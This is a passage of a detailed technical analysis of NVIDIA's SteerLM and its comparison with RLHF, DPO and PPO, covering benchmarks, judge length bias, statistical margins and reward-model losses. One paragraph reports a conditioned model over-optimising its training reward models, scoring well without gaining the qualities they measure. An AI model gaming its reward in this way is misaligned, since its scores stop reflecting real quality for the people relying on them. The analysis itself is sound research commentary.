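| SFT | None | 6.29 | 0.493 | 604 | 1,024 |

SteerLM did best on both tests. Twelve volunteers then ranked three models' answers to the first-turn questions, again without knowing which model wrote which answer. They preferred SteerLM to the RLHF baseline 62.9% of the time and to Llama 2 Chat 57.5% of the time. They had no clear preference between the two RLHF models (50.8% to 49.2%), which suggests that the RLHF baseline was reasonable, at least by the standard of Meta's model.

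SteerLM's MT-Bench scores vary widely by subject. NVIDIA's model card lists 9.7 for humanities but only 4.55 for maths and 4.75 for coding. Wang and colleagues still found large gains over Llama 2 Chat in maths, coding, reasoning and extracting facts from text, where answers must be correct as well as well written.

SteerLM also took much less compute to train than RLHF. On the 256 GPUs that Wang and colleagues used, the figures in the table work out to about 6 hours for SteerLM and 28 for RLHF. The gap may be even larger, because the DPO and RLHF figures probably leave out the initial SFT stage. Training with DPO on Open Assistant took the same 1,024 GPU-hours as SFT, although DPO starts from the finished SFT model. Adding the SFT stage would bring RLHF to 8,192 GPU-hours and DPO to between 2,048 and 3,072, both more than SteerLM. However, NVIDIA's faster generation software has since sped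 up PPO, so SteerLM's advantage might be smaller today.

### The RLHF model never saw the HelpSteer ratings

All the models started from the same pretrained model but used different human feedback. SteerLM used the HelpSteer ratings through its prediction model, while the RLHF and DPO models used only feedback from HH-RLHF or Open Assistant. Better data may therefore explain some or all of SteerLM's win.

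Another run in the same paper suggests that much of SteerLM's advantage came from the data. When Wang and colleagues left the five HelpSteer attributes out of the score line, keeping only the Open Assistant ones, SteerLM's MT-Bench score fell from 7.54 to 6.9, below RLHF's 7.21 and about level with the 6.98 that DPO scored on Open Assistant. The HelpSteer attributes therefore added 0.64 points, nearly twice SteerLM's margin over RLHF.

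Of the 2023 experiments, the comparison of SteerLM with DPO on Open Assistant comes closest to testing two methods on the same data. Response lengths are similar, at 825 characters for SteerLM without the HelpSteer attributes and 835 for DPO. The two score nearly the same on MT-Bench. SteerLM scores higher on TruthfulQA, 0.539 against 0.502, so the method may have a small advantage.

Wang and colleagues could have trained the other methods on the HelpSteer ratings by converting them into preference pairs, as they later did with HelpSteer2. They present the results as a comparison with models that developers could build from existing open datasets, and SteerLM won that comparison. The comparison was a fair way to show that the new dataset was useful, but it does not show that SteerLM is better than RLHF, because a developer with the HelpSteer ratings could use them for either method.

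The baselines could also have been tuned more. Wang and colleagues report only one KL penalty each for RLHF (0.005) and DPO (0.2), and both methods can be sensitive to this choice.

### Did the judges just prefer longer answers?

SteerLM 43B's answers in the Vicuna test averaged 1,906 characters, 60% more than ChatGPT-3.5's 1,193. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to prefer long answers with many different words, and that this could explain part of SteerLM's lead. Leaving out ChatGPT, the other seven models rank in the same order by GPT-4's Elo as by answer length. This could also happen if better models write fuller answers, and ChatGPT is an important exception, since it came fourth with the second-shortest answers.

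Their main reply is the human evaluation. SteerLM led the closest competitor by 74 Elo points when GPT-4 judged and by 59 when people did, and they conclude that GPT-4 has only a slight bias toward longer answers. But the closest competitor was Guanaco in the first case and ChatGPT in the second. Comparing SteerLM with the same model each time gives a different picture:

| SteerLM 43B's lead over | When GPT-4 judged | When people judged | Length of SteerLM's answers compared with this model's |
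|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 116 | 59 | 60% longer |
| Guanaco 65B | 74 | 63 | 16% longer |

SteerLM's lead over ChatGPT, whose answers were much shorter, was half as large with human judges as with GPT-4, while its lead over Guanaco barely changed. This would be expected if GPT-4 favored longer answers. The comparison is rough, since GPT-4 rated eight models and people rated only three, but it suggests that the bias was more than slight. SteerLM still led with the human judges.

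Later studies of other model judges also found a preference for length. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that compares model judges with human annotators, the judges chose the longer answer 4.7 points more often than the annotators did, on average. The gap ranged from 11.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to slightly below zero for two small models. When the annotators considered two answers equally good but the judge picked one, it picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. On medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better, after adjusting for which model had written the answer and where it appeared in the list.

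Some of this preference for longer answers is reasonable because, as *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) notes, they usually contain more information. Dong and colleagues similarly point out that most of the Vicuna prompts are open-ended and call for a detailed reply. People also tend to like longer answers, so human ratings can show whether GPT-4 favors length more than people do, but not whether SteerLM's answers would still win at equal length.

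The second experiment has the same problem. The SteerLM model's answers were 43% longer than the RLHF model's, and its score line included `verbosity:4`, a setting for long answers. The baselines had no such line and had learned from much shorter replies, averaging 311 characters in HH-RLHF and 396 in Open Assistant. Wang and colleagues treat the extra length as a success, describing SteerLM's answers as sufficiently detailed, the open-data baselines' as succinct and Llama 2 Chat's as highly verbose.

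Length cannot explain all of SteerLM's advantage, though. Llama 2 Chat wrote the longest answers but scored lower on MT-Bench than every model except plain SFT, and the human raters preferred SteerLM's shorter answers. The length of a model's own answers doesn't affect TruthfulQA, where the model only assigns probabilities to answers that are already written. SteerLM scored 0.561 there, against 0.504 for RLHF. This is some of the best evidence that its advantage goes beyond longer answers, although the HelpSteer correctness ratings could be the reason for the higher score.

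Wang and colleagues could easily have checked this by lowering SteerLM's verbosity score until its answers were about as long as the RLHF model's, then having GPT-4 grade them again. Neither paper includes this test.

### Eighty prompts, and some outside votes

Both experiments used only 80 questions. MT-Bench grades two turns per question, so SteerLM's lead of 0.33 over RLHF amounts to about 53 points across 160 grades. If six of SteerLM's answers had received a 1 instead of a 10, the lead would have disappeared.

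The human win rates are also uncertain. Twelve raters judged 20 prompts each, giving 240 comparisons for every pair of models. SteerLM won 151 against the RLHF model (62.9%) and 138 against Llama 2 Chat (57.5%). If the judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. But three people judged each prompt and partly agreed with each other (Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.383), which widens the margin to roughly 8 points. SteerLM's win rate against the RLHF model is still comfortably above an even split, but its win rate against Llama 2 Chat could be due to chance.

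The Vicuna prompts were probably also too easy to separate good models from very good ones. LMSYS, the research group that created both benchmarks, introduced MT-Bench as a harder test in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). Guanaco 65B, which had finished slightly ahead of ChatGPT-3.5 on the Vicuna test, scored 6.41 on MT-Bench, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.94. NVIDIA's later and larger SteerLM model scored 7.54, also below GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first paper's claim to have outperformed ChatGPT therefore does not hold on MT-Bench.

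People outside NVIDIA have also compared the models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They had cast more than 130,000 valid votes by December 2023, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which names Tulu-2-DPO-70B, a model trained with DPO, as one of the two leading open models. NVIDIA made a narrower claim for its own model, that it had the best MT-Bench score among models that were open to commercial use and trained on open datasets.

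The site, now called LMArena, later ranked the SteerLM model too. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) rates SteerLM at 1141 on hard prompts as of October 2025, compared with 1155 for Llama 2 Chat and 1183 for Tulu-2-DPO. SteerLM had only 790 votes and a margin of error of 21 points, so it could be level with Llama 2 Chat. A January 2026 edition of LMArena's *Text Arena* covers all prompts and has more votes. It rates SteerLM at 1156 (3,584 votes, margin of error 13) and Llama 2 Chat at 1172 (38,491 votes, margin of error 5). The difference implies that visitors would prefer Llama 2 Chat about 52% of the time, whereas NVIDIA's volunteers had preferred SteerLM 57.5% of the time. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because visitors ask different questions from those in MT-Bench, but with ordinary users SteerLM was at best level with the RLHF model Meta built from the same pretrained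 weights.

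## How does it compare when RLHF uses the same ratings?

In the 2023 experiments, SteerLM was the only method that learned from NVIDIA's own ratings, so its lead could have come from the data. Wang and colleagues ran a fairer test in June 2024. They trained a reward model on the HelpSteer2 ratings, then used the ratings or the reward model to train Meta's pretrained Llama 3 70B with DPO, PPO, SteerLM and SteerLM 2.0. SteerLM 2.0 came first on one of four benchmarks. On the other three, it did slightly worse than the plain SFT model that DPO and PPO had started from.

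### How each method used the ratings

The SFT model learned from the Daring Anteater conversations without any scores. DPO then trained that model further on pairs of HelpSteer2 answers, ordered only by helpfulness, one of the five human ratings.

In a further stage, which Wang and colleagues call iterative DPO, the DPO model generated ten answers to each of 20,000 Daring Anteater prompts. The reward model scored them, and the best and worst of each ten became a new training pair. In PPO, the model being trained answered the HelpSteer2 prompts, and the reward model scored each answer. For SteerLM, the reward model labelled the Daring Anteater answers on all five attributes. SteerLM 2.0 then trained the resulting model toward the distribution of answers that the reward model implies for the requested scores.

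The reward model outputs five numbers per answer, but PPO needs a single reward, and iterative DPO needs a single ranking. Wang and colleagues therefore combined three of the five into a "goodness score":

$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}.$$

An answer rated 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores 7.6, while a HelpSteer2 answer with average human ratings scores about 5.9. Helpfulness and correctness nearly always rise and fall together, so a weaker answer usually loses points on both. Losing one point on each lowers the score by 1.45, while losing a point of coherence lowers it by only 0.45. PPO was therefore in effect trained on helpfulness, with a small bonus for coherence.

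Wang and colleagues chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench. Their weights for all the attributes include 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity, but the goodness score leaves both out. SteerLM 2.0 aimed for a score of 2 on each. If these two attributes help a model write better answers, SteerLM should have had an advantage.

### Four benchmarks

Wang and colleagues used MT-Bench and TruthfulQA, as in 2023, and added AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 fairly simple requests, such as how to wrap a present neatly. A GPT-4 Turbo model compares each answer with one of its own, and the score is the percentage of wins, adjusted for the judge's bias towards long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, more than half of them about coding, and its score is the percentage of wins against an early version of GPT-4.

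| Model | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval (± standard error) | Arena-Hard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 ± 1.4 | 39.6 (37.3 to 42.0) |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 ± 1.4 | 41.8 (39.5 to 44.1) |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 ± 1.4 | 42.5 (40.4 to 44.9) |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 ± 1.4 | 39.9 (37.5 to 41.9) |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 ± 1.4 | 39.3 (36.7 to 41.7) |
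| SteerLM 2.0, one round | 8.24 | 0.591 | 31.1 ± 1.4 | 38.8 (36.5 to 41.5) |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 ± 1.4 | 39.1 (36.9 to 41.5) |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 8.16 | 0.618 | 34.4 ± 1.4 | 41.1 (39.1 to 43.3) |

The last row is Meta's chat model, which was trained on about 10 million examples. Wang and colleagues point out that on every benchmark, at least one of their models matched or beat it with about 1% of the data. But it took three different models to cover all the benchmarks.

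Length does not complicate this comparison as it did in 2023, because the seven NVIDIA models all averaged between 1,444 and 1,532 characters per MT-Bench answer. PPO's answers were slightly shorter than the SFT model's even though its reward had no length penalty, so a single reward did not lead to padding here.

Most of the gaps could be due to chance. On Arena-Hard, PPO leads SteerLM 2.0 by 0.8 points and iterative DPO leads it by 3.4, with a margin of error of about 3 on each difference. On AlpacaEval, the leads are 3.2 and 4.0 points, with a margin of about 3.8. Iterative DPO's lead is just outside the margin on both benchmarks, but with this many pairs of models to compare, one would expect a few gaps of that size even if all the methods were equally good. The margins are probably a little too wide, because they treat the models' errors as independent even though all the models answered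 the same prompts.

Wang and colleagues give no error estimates for the other two benchmarks. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the standard error of a score is at most 0.017. PPO scores 0.070 below iterative DPO, so that difference is real, and the 0.042 gap between iterative DPO and SteerLM 2.0 probably is too.

SteerLM 2.0's lead over PPO on MT-Bench is much less secure. The lead is 0.15, or 24 points in total across 160 graded answers, so it would disappear if three of SteerLM 2.0's answers dropped from a 9 to a 1. Shen and colleagues at NVIDIA had dismissed a difference of 0.11 on this test as noise.

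MT-Bench may also rate SteerLM more favorably than people do. Wang and colleagues compared MT-Bench scores with Chatbot Arena ratings for ten models in March 2024, and the 2023 SteerLM model had the lowest rating from Arena visitors, 1076. It beat Llama 2 70B and Yi-34B on MT-Bench, but their Arena ratings were higher, at 1082 and 1099. This is only one model, and the gap to Llama 2 is tiny, but it agrees with the later Arena results.

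The comparison was part of a check on GPT-4 as a judge. MT-Bench gives the judge reference answers for its 30 maths, coding and reasoning questions, and Wang and colleagues found that 13 of the original GPT-4 answers were wrong. They replaced them and switched to GPT-4 Turbo, which grades about 0.8 points lower on average, so the 8.28 here cannot be compared with SteerLM's 7.54 in 2023. The mistakes also cast some doubt on SteerLM's large gains in these subjects in 2023, because the older judge graded those answers.

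### Why did each method win where it did?

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for each result, but they did not run experiments to test any of them.

HelpSteer2 attributes DPO's success on TruthfulQA and Arena-Hard to its training pairs. The helpfulness and correctness ratings are so closely correlated that learning to prefer the more helpful answer mostly means learning to prefer the accurate one, which both benchmarks reward. But PPO's reward gave correctness even more weight than helpfulness, and PPO had the worst TruthfulQA score. How DPO learns, or how far it moved the model, must also matter.

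The HelpSteer2 paper suggests that PPO's TruthfulQA score may be low because the HelpSteer2 prompts contain few multiple-choice questions, so the model drifted in a way that made it worse at answering them. But DPO trained on answers to the same prompts, and its score rose by 0.03. The prompts could therefore explain PPO's low score only in combination with the way PPO samples new answers.

The paper suggests that PPO did best on AlpacaEval because the requests there are so simple that most models answer them correctly, so a small improvement in style is enough to win. But PPO improved on SFT by only 0.3 points, which is far too small to need an explanation. The losses of about three points or more for both iterative DPO and SteerLM 2.0 do need one, and the paper does not discuss them.

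SteerLM's win on MT-Bench may well be partly due to the number of answers SteerLM 2.0 trains on. Many MT-Bench prompts contain several requirements at once, such as summarising a story in three bullet points without using verbs. SteerLM 2.0 trains on ten slightly different answers to each prompt and learns to favour the ones that avoid the others' mistakes, whereas DPO uses two answers at a time and PPO uses one. But plain SteerLM, which trains on one existing answer per prompt, already scored 8.17, about two thirds of the way from SFT's score to SteerLM 2.0's. Training SteerLM 2.0 with only two samples per prompt would have directly tested how much the extra answers help.

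### What was still unequal

The methods started from the same ratings, but they differed in several other ways that could easily have changed the ranking.

| | Iterative DPO | PPO | SteerLM 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Daring Anteater | HelpSteer2 | Daring Anteater |
| New answers generated for training | 200,000 | About 8,200 | 400,000 |
| Attributes in the reward or target | 3 | 3 | 5 |
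| Learning rates tried | 4 | 5 | 1 reported |
| KL penalties tried | 2 | 5 | None to set |
| Computing time (node-hours) | 656 | 32 | 1,184 |

PPO ran for 64 steps of 128 answers each, so SteerLM 2.0 learned from nearly 50 times as many generated answers. PPO also used far less compute, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues had found in 2023. The PPO and DPO figures leave out the 128 node-hours (hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs) for the SFT model, but even after adding those, SteerLM 2.0 used about seven times as many node-hours as PPO. Most of SteerLM 2.0's compute went to generating text without NVIDIA's faster software, which PPO did use, so the gap would be smaller if both had used it. Still, a developer choosing between them on compute in 2024 would no longer have had an obvious reason to pick SteerLM.

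Tuning probably favoured the RLHF methods. Wang and colleagues searched over learning rates and penalties for DPO and PPO but report no search for SteerLM 2.0, though they did choose SteerLM's complexity and verbosity settings by trying them out. They describe the training as best-effort and warn that the scores may not be the best each method can achieve.

The most awkward problem is that they used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep. They evaluated PPO every 4 steps, which gives 16 checkpoints. If all 16 were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the highest score would be about 1.8 standard deviations above their true level. Every method benefits from this to some extent, but they do not report how many SteerLM checkpoints they compared, so we can't tell how much it affected SteerLM's lead. SteerLM won only on MT-Bench, the same benchmark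 they used to select checkpoints.

### Conditioning helps most when the training answers are mixed

Wang and colleagues also trained an SFT model and a plain SteerLM model on the Open Assistant answers, with scores from the same reward model. Volunteers wrote the Open Assistant answers, which vary widely in quality, while a strong model wrote most of the answers in Daring Anteater. The table shows the change from SFT to SteerLM on each dataset.

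| Benchmark | Open Assistant (mixed quality) | Daring Anteater (mostly good) |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.75 to 7.44 (+0.69) | 7.96 to 8.17 (+0.21) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.514 to 0.571 (+0.058) | 0.603 to 0.592 (−0.011) |
| AlpacaEval | 13.9 to 20.9 (+6.9) | 32.9 to 31.1 (−1.8) |
| Arena-Hard | 9.8 to 19.2 (+9.4) | 39.6 to 39.3 (−0.3) |

Adding the scores helped on all four benchmarks when the answers were of mixed quality, and the gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard were several times the margin of error. When the answers were good, adding the scores helped only on MT-Bench. This fits the expectation that the score line matters little when nearly all the answers are good.

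SteerLM's answers were also 48% longer than SFT's on the Open Assistant data, so some of the gain there may come from length. But AlpacaEval's score, which adjusts for length, still rose by half.

The ablation compares SteerLM only with SFT, so it does not show that SteerLM is the best way to use mixed data. In the 2023 experiments, DPO on Open Assistant pairs gained the same 0.69 points over SFT on MT-Bench. The pretrained model and the judge were different, but it seems likely that any method that separates good answers from bad ones would get much of this improvement. Switching from Open Assistant to Daring Anteater, which has better answers, raised plain SFT by 1.21 points, more than SteerLM gained on either dataset.

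NVIDIA's next paper in the series, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (October 2024), did not use SteerLM. Wang and colleagues instead improved Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with DPO, PPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. By then their best reward model was a Bradley-Terry model, whose rewards could not have gone into a score line. That may be why they dropped SteerLM, or they may have found the other methods good enough.

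### Later comparisons by other researchers

Three studies from 2026 compare supervised training on scored answers with reinforcement learning. They test the same basic idea as SteerLM on newer models or against newer methods, but none of them reruns SteerLM or uses the HelpSteer attributes or human judges.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) come closest to SteerLM in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to avoid toxic text and to write correct, fast code. In the basic version of their method, they sorted existing answers into five equal groups by score, put a token naming the group before each answer, and asked for the top group at run time. They compared this with SFT on only the best quarter of the answers, with PPO, and with Quark, a 2022 method that also labels answers by group but keeps generating new ones. They ran each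 experiment with three random seeds.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic answer in 5 tries | Programs that pass the tests | Code efficiency (0 to 1) | Training time for code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best quarter | 3.2% | 72.3% | 0.563 | 11.6 hours |
| Basic score conditioning | 2.7% | 71.8% | 0.650 | Not reported |
| Improved score conditioning | 1.9% | 77.7% | 0.714 | 12.4 hours |
| Quark | 1.5% | 81.3% | 0.730 | 20.8 hours |
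| PPO | 1.3% | 82.6% | 0.719 | 24.5 hours |

Basic conditioning made the code faster but no more likely to work. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, 62.9% of programs passed with basic conditioning, compared with 63.5% after SFT on the best quarter of the answers. This suggests that conditioning on a score works about as well as discarding the weaker answers.

In the improved version, a label is a sentence saying that the answer scores above some threshold, rather than that it belongs to a group such as "group 4". One good answer serves as an example for every threshold it exceeds. This worked much better, with a pass rate of 77.7% on code, compared with 67.5% for DPO. But Li and colleagues kept only thresholds above the median, so at least the worse half of the answers dropped out of training. When they put the low thresholds back, the pass rate fell to 74.3%.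 SteerLM's developers had kept poor answers in the data on the theory that a low score makes them harmless, but here including them did some harm.

PPO and Quark still scored highest on correctness, but they took about twice as long to train as SFT. On code efficiency, the difference between the improved method and PPO was within the noise, though Li and colleagues warn that their coding data contains solutions at every level of efficiency, which suits a method that learns from existing answers. Quark also conditions on scores, and it did about as well as PPO on every measure, so the remaining gap seems to come less from conditioning than from training on a fixed set of answers. A model that keeps sampling new answers during training can learn from its own mistakes.

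*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) tests how much that repeated sampling helps. It compares GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm that judges each answer against others to the same prompt, with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which generates many answers, keeps the correct ones and imitates them. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does not condition on scores, but it is very similar to training a model on machine-labelled answers and then asking it for the top score. On problems with checkable answers, GRPO led by 10.9 percentage points on a curated set of prompts and by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets. Both methods generated the same number of answers on those two sets, so GRPO's lead there did not come from generating more.

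Three rounds of sampling from the current model recovered only 3.2 of the 10.9 points, a much smaller benefit from repeated sampling than Quark's result suggests. The difference may arise because Quark also trains on its failures, labelled as such, while rejection sampling discards them. It could also come from the tasks, since *Is it RL or Data?* covers one base model and one family of synthetic problems.

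*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) reports a less favourable result for conditioning. They wanted a single model that lets the user choose how to trade off goals such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. Their method, MAESTRO, writes the weight of each goal into the prompt and trains with PPO. One of the baselines they compared it with was Rewards-in-Context, a 2024 method that writes target reward values into the prompt and trains by SFT, and which they group with SteerLM. All the models started from Llama 2 7B.

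Lee and colleagues measured the reward that answers earned under each of eleven mixes of harmlessness and helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context averaged 0.83 and MAESTRO, which uses reinforcement learning, averaged 1.32, with a spread of about 0.04 between the five seeds. On humour and helpfulness, they scored 0.90 and 1.51 respectively. Rewards-in-Context beat Panacea, another method that trains one model for all mixes, on both pairs. It took 20.1 GPU-hours to train, because it also has several rounds of generating and relabelling answers, while MAESTRO took 9.0. Training a separate PPO model for each of the eleven mixes took 101.9.

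The developers ran these tests on their own method, and the small reward models that supplied the training signal also graded the answers. Lee and colleagues addressed the grading problem by rescoring the harmlessness and helpfulness answers with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context did so much worse that they describe it as collapsing. They suggest that it had learned to score well on the training reward models rather than to produce the qualities those models were meant to measure. Over-optimisation of this kind is the usual complaint against RLHF, and supervised training on a reward model's scores evidently does not prevent it.

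## Are five ratings better than a single score or preference?

NVIDIA's raters gave every answer five scores, but DPO and PPO used only some of them. Asking raters for one overall score, or for the better of two answers, would have been simpler, so the case for five ratings depends on what the extra scores add.

### Length and scale

Wang and colleagues argue in the HelpSteer2 paper that a reward model trained to predict verbosity as well is less likely to mistake length for quality. This is plausible, but the training loss doesn't guarantee it. The loss sums a separate squared error for each attribute, and each attribute has its own weights in the final layer. If the rest of the network stayed fixed, the helpfulness weights would be the same whether or not the model also predicted verbosity. Any benefit must therefore come from the shared layers, which may learn to represent length more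 distinctly. If raters scored long answers as more helpful than they were, the model will learn the same bias. Developers can still use the verbosity score to penalize length in the combined score, as NVIDIA did with a weight of −0.4 in one of its formulas.

Their other argument is about scale. A Bradley-Terry reward has no fixed zero, and the zero can even differ from prompt to prompt. If we replace the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with

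$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

for any function $f$ of the prompt, the loss stays the same. An answer with a reward of 4 may therefore be worse than an answer to another prompt with a reward of 2. The rewards from NVIDIA's best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7 on RewardBench, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

Ratings have a fixed scale, which SteerLM needs for its score line. The scale also helps developers filter training data by keeping every answer above a threshold. It matters less for RLHF. The version of REINFORCE that NVIDIA later used draws four answers to each prompt and subtracts from each reward the average of the other three, so the prompt-only offset $f(x)$ cancels. The fixed scale is a reason to prefer ratings to comparisons, but not five ratings to one, because a model that predicts only helpfulness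 has the same scale.

### Leaving out one attribute at a time

In the HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues tested the five attributes directly by retraining the Llama 2 70B SteerLM model several times, each time leaving one attribute out of the score line. They measured correctness with TruthfulQA, coherence with perplexity (how poorly another language model predicts a text, so lower is better), and complexity with a formula that estimates the US school grade a text suits.

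| Attribute left out | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Perplexity | Reading grade | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.561 | 2.88 | 8.66 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 3.07 | 8.57 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 3.01 | 8.99 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 2.97 | 8.27 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 2.87 | 8.02 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 3.72 | 8.33 | 1,022 |
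| All five | 6.90 | 0.539 | 6.14 | 7.95 | 825 |

The MT-Bench score fell whichever attribute was removed, and Wang and colleagues conclude that all five contribute. Oddly, the five separate drops add up to 2.29 points, while removing all five attributes at once lowered the score by only 0.64. Removing correctness alone lowered it almost as much, even though helpfulness and correctness are so closely correlated that one would expect the model to do nearly as well with only one of them.

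One possible explanation is that the full model's 7.54 was high by chance. Every other version is compared with that score, and the paper reports only one score per version. If the full model's true level were 7.3, four of the five drops would shrink to between 0.13 and 0.23, not much more than the 0.11 that Shen and colleagues at NVIDIA treated as noise. The drop for correctness would still be larger, at 0.38.

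Wang and colleagues also report that removing an attribute makes the model do worse on the measure of that attribute. This holds up well for the two style attributes, since of the five, removing complexity lowered the reading grade most and removing verbosity shortened the answers most. It holds less well for correctness and coherence. TruthfulQA scores fell further without coherence, complexity or verbosity than without correctness, and perplexity rose more without helpfulness, correctness or verbosity than without coherence. The style labels seem to carry more specific information than the quality labels, which are closer to interchangeable.

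The model's TruthfulQA score rose from 0.561 to 0.575 when the helpfulness rating was left out. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training for helpfulness alone, as most RLHF does, may make a model less accurate than it could be. The evidence is weak, because the rise is smaller than the standard error of a single score (up to 0.017). Wang and colleagues also note that the model wrote at the highest reading grade when the correctness rating was left out, and they warn that a model may learn to sound sophisticated without being right.

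### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

The ablation tests the score line that SteerLM's chat model reads, but a developer can also use the ratings to train a reward model without conditioning on them, which is a separate test. NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model, trained on only about 10,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer2, got 92.0% on RewardBench, the highest score on the leaderboard in June 2024. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra information in five ratings. However, the original HelpSteer data has the same five ratings, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on it got only 66.1%, so HelpSteer2's better data probably explains most of the result.

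NVIDIA published a fairer test four months later with HelpSteer2-Preference. After scoring two answers to a prompt, the HelpSteer2 raters had also chosen the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie. Filtering left 7,118 pairs. The choices correlate strongly with the difference in helpfulness ratings (0.90), but they contain some information that the ratings lack. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

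Because the prompts, answers and raters were the same, Wang and colleagues could compare reward models trained on ratings with reward models trained on preferences. The rating models used squared error. For the preference models, they tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. Let $r_c$ be the reward of the preferred answer, $r_r$ the reward of the rejected one, $m$ the strength of the preference from 1 to 3, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Then

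$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regular}} = -\log\sigma(r_c-r_r),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(r_c-r_r-m),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(r_c-r_r).$$

The regular loss ignores how strong the preference was. The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, pushes the reward gap to exceed $m$. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, multiplies the regular loss by $m$, which has the same effect as showing the model a strong preference three times and a slight one once. For a pair in which raters found one answer much better ($m=3$), the losses are:

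| Reward gap the model gives | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 (wrong) | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 (wrong) | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

With the margin loss, a model that ranks the answers correctly by a gap of 1 still gets a loss of 2.13, which could push it to change a correct prediction. The scaled loss penalizes correct rankings less and bad mistakes more. It also gives less weight to slight preferences, where raters are most likely to make errors.

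All the reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and they scored as follows on RewardBench:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All five ratings | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0% |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness rating, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1% |

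The best model trained only on ratings and the best one trained only on preferences performed about equally well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in it, including the strength of a preference.

The four extra ratings did not help here. The five-rating model did slightly worse than the helpfulness-only model, even though Wang and colleagues tuned its attribute weights on RewardBench itself. They tried every combination of weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, more than four million in all. With 2,985 pairs and accuracy around 93%, the standard error is at least half a point, so the 0.6-point gap could be due to chance. Still, if the extra ratings made the model much better at recognising a good answer, this test should have shown it. The five-rating model did better only in the category that tests whether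 a model can tell good answers from great ones, by 85.5% to 84.2%.

The best result came from training on the helpfulness rating first and the preferences second. The reverse order gave 92.2%, probably because Bradley-Terry rewards are so far from the 0 to 4 scale that the second stage starts with large errors. When Wang and colleagues replaced the real preferences with pairs made from the helpfulness ratings, the second stage added nothing (92.9%). So the gain seems to come from what raters express in a direct comparison rather than from the extra round of training. Extending the second stage's weight changes further in the same direction raised the score from 93.7% to 94.1%, but a search set the size of the extension, so some of that gain may be tuning.

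NVIDIA's best reward model therefore used one of the five ratings. The raters' written reasons for their preferences suggest why complexity adds so little. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify these explanations and found that 77.5% discussed helpfulness and 61.4% correctness, but only 23.6% discussed verbosity and 8.0% complexity. Verbosity and complexity ratings are still worth collecting if users want to control those attributes, because SteerLM needs labels for them that a helpfulness-only model cannot supply.

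In the later HelpSteer3-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA call RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the strongest reward models, partly because scores had passed 95% and partly because its pairs contain clues to the right answer. In its maths questions, the correct solutions put the result in a box and the wrong ones use a different format, so a model can choose correctly without checking the maths. The researchers switched to a harder benchmark, RM-Bench, but did not include a five-rating model, so NVIDIA's only matched comparison uses a benchmark its researchers have since dropped.

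### Do extra ratings make a reward model harder to fool?

RewardBench tests a reward model only on existing answers, so a model can score well there and still be vulnerable to over-optimisation in RLHF.

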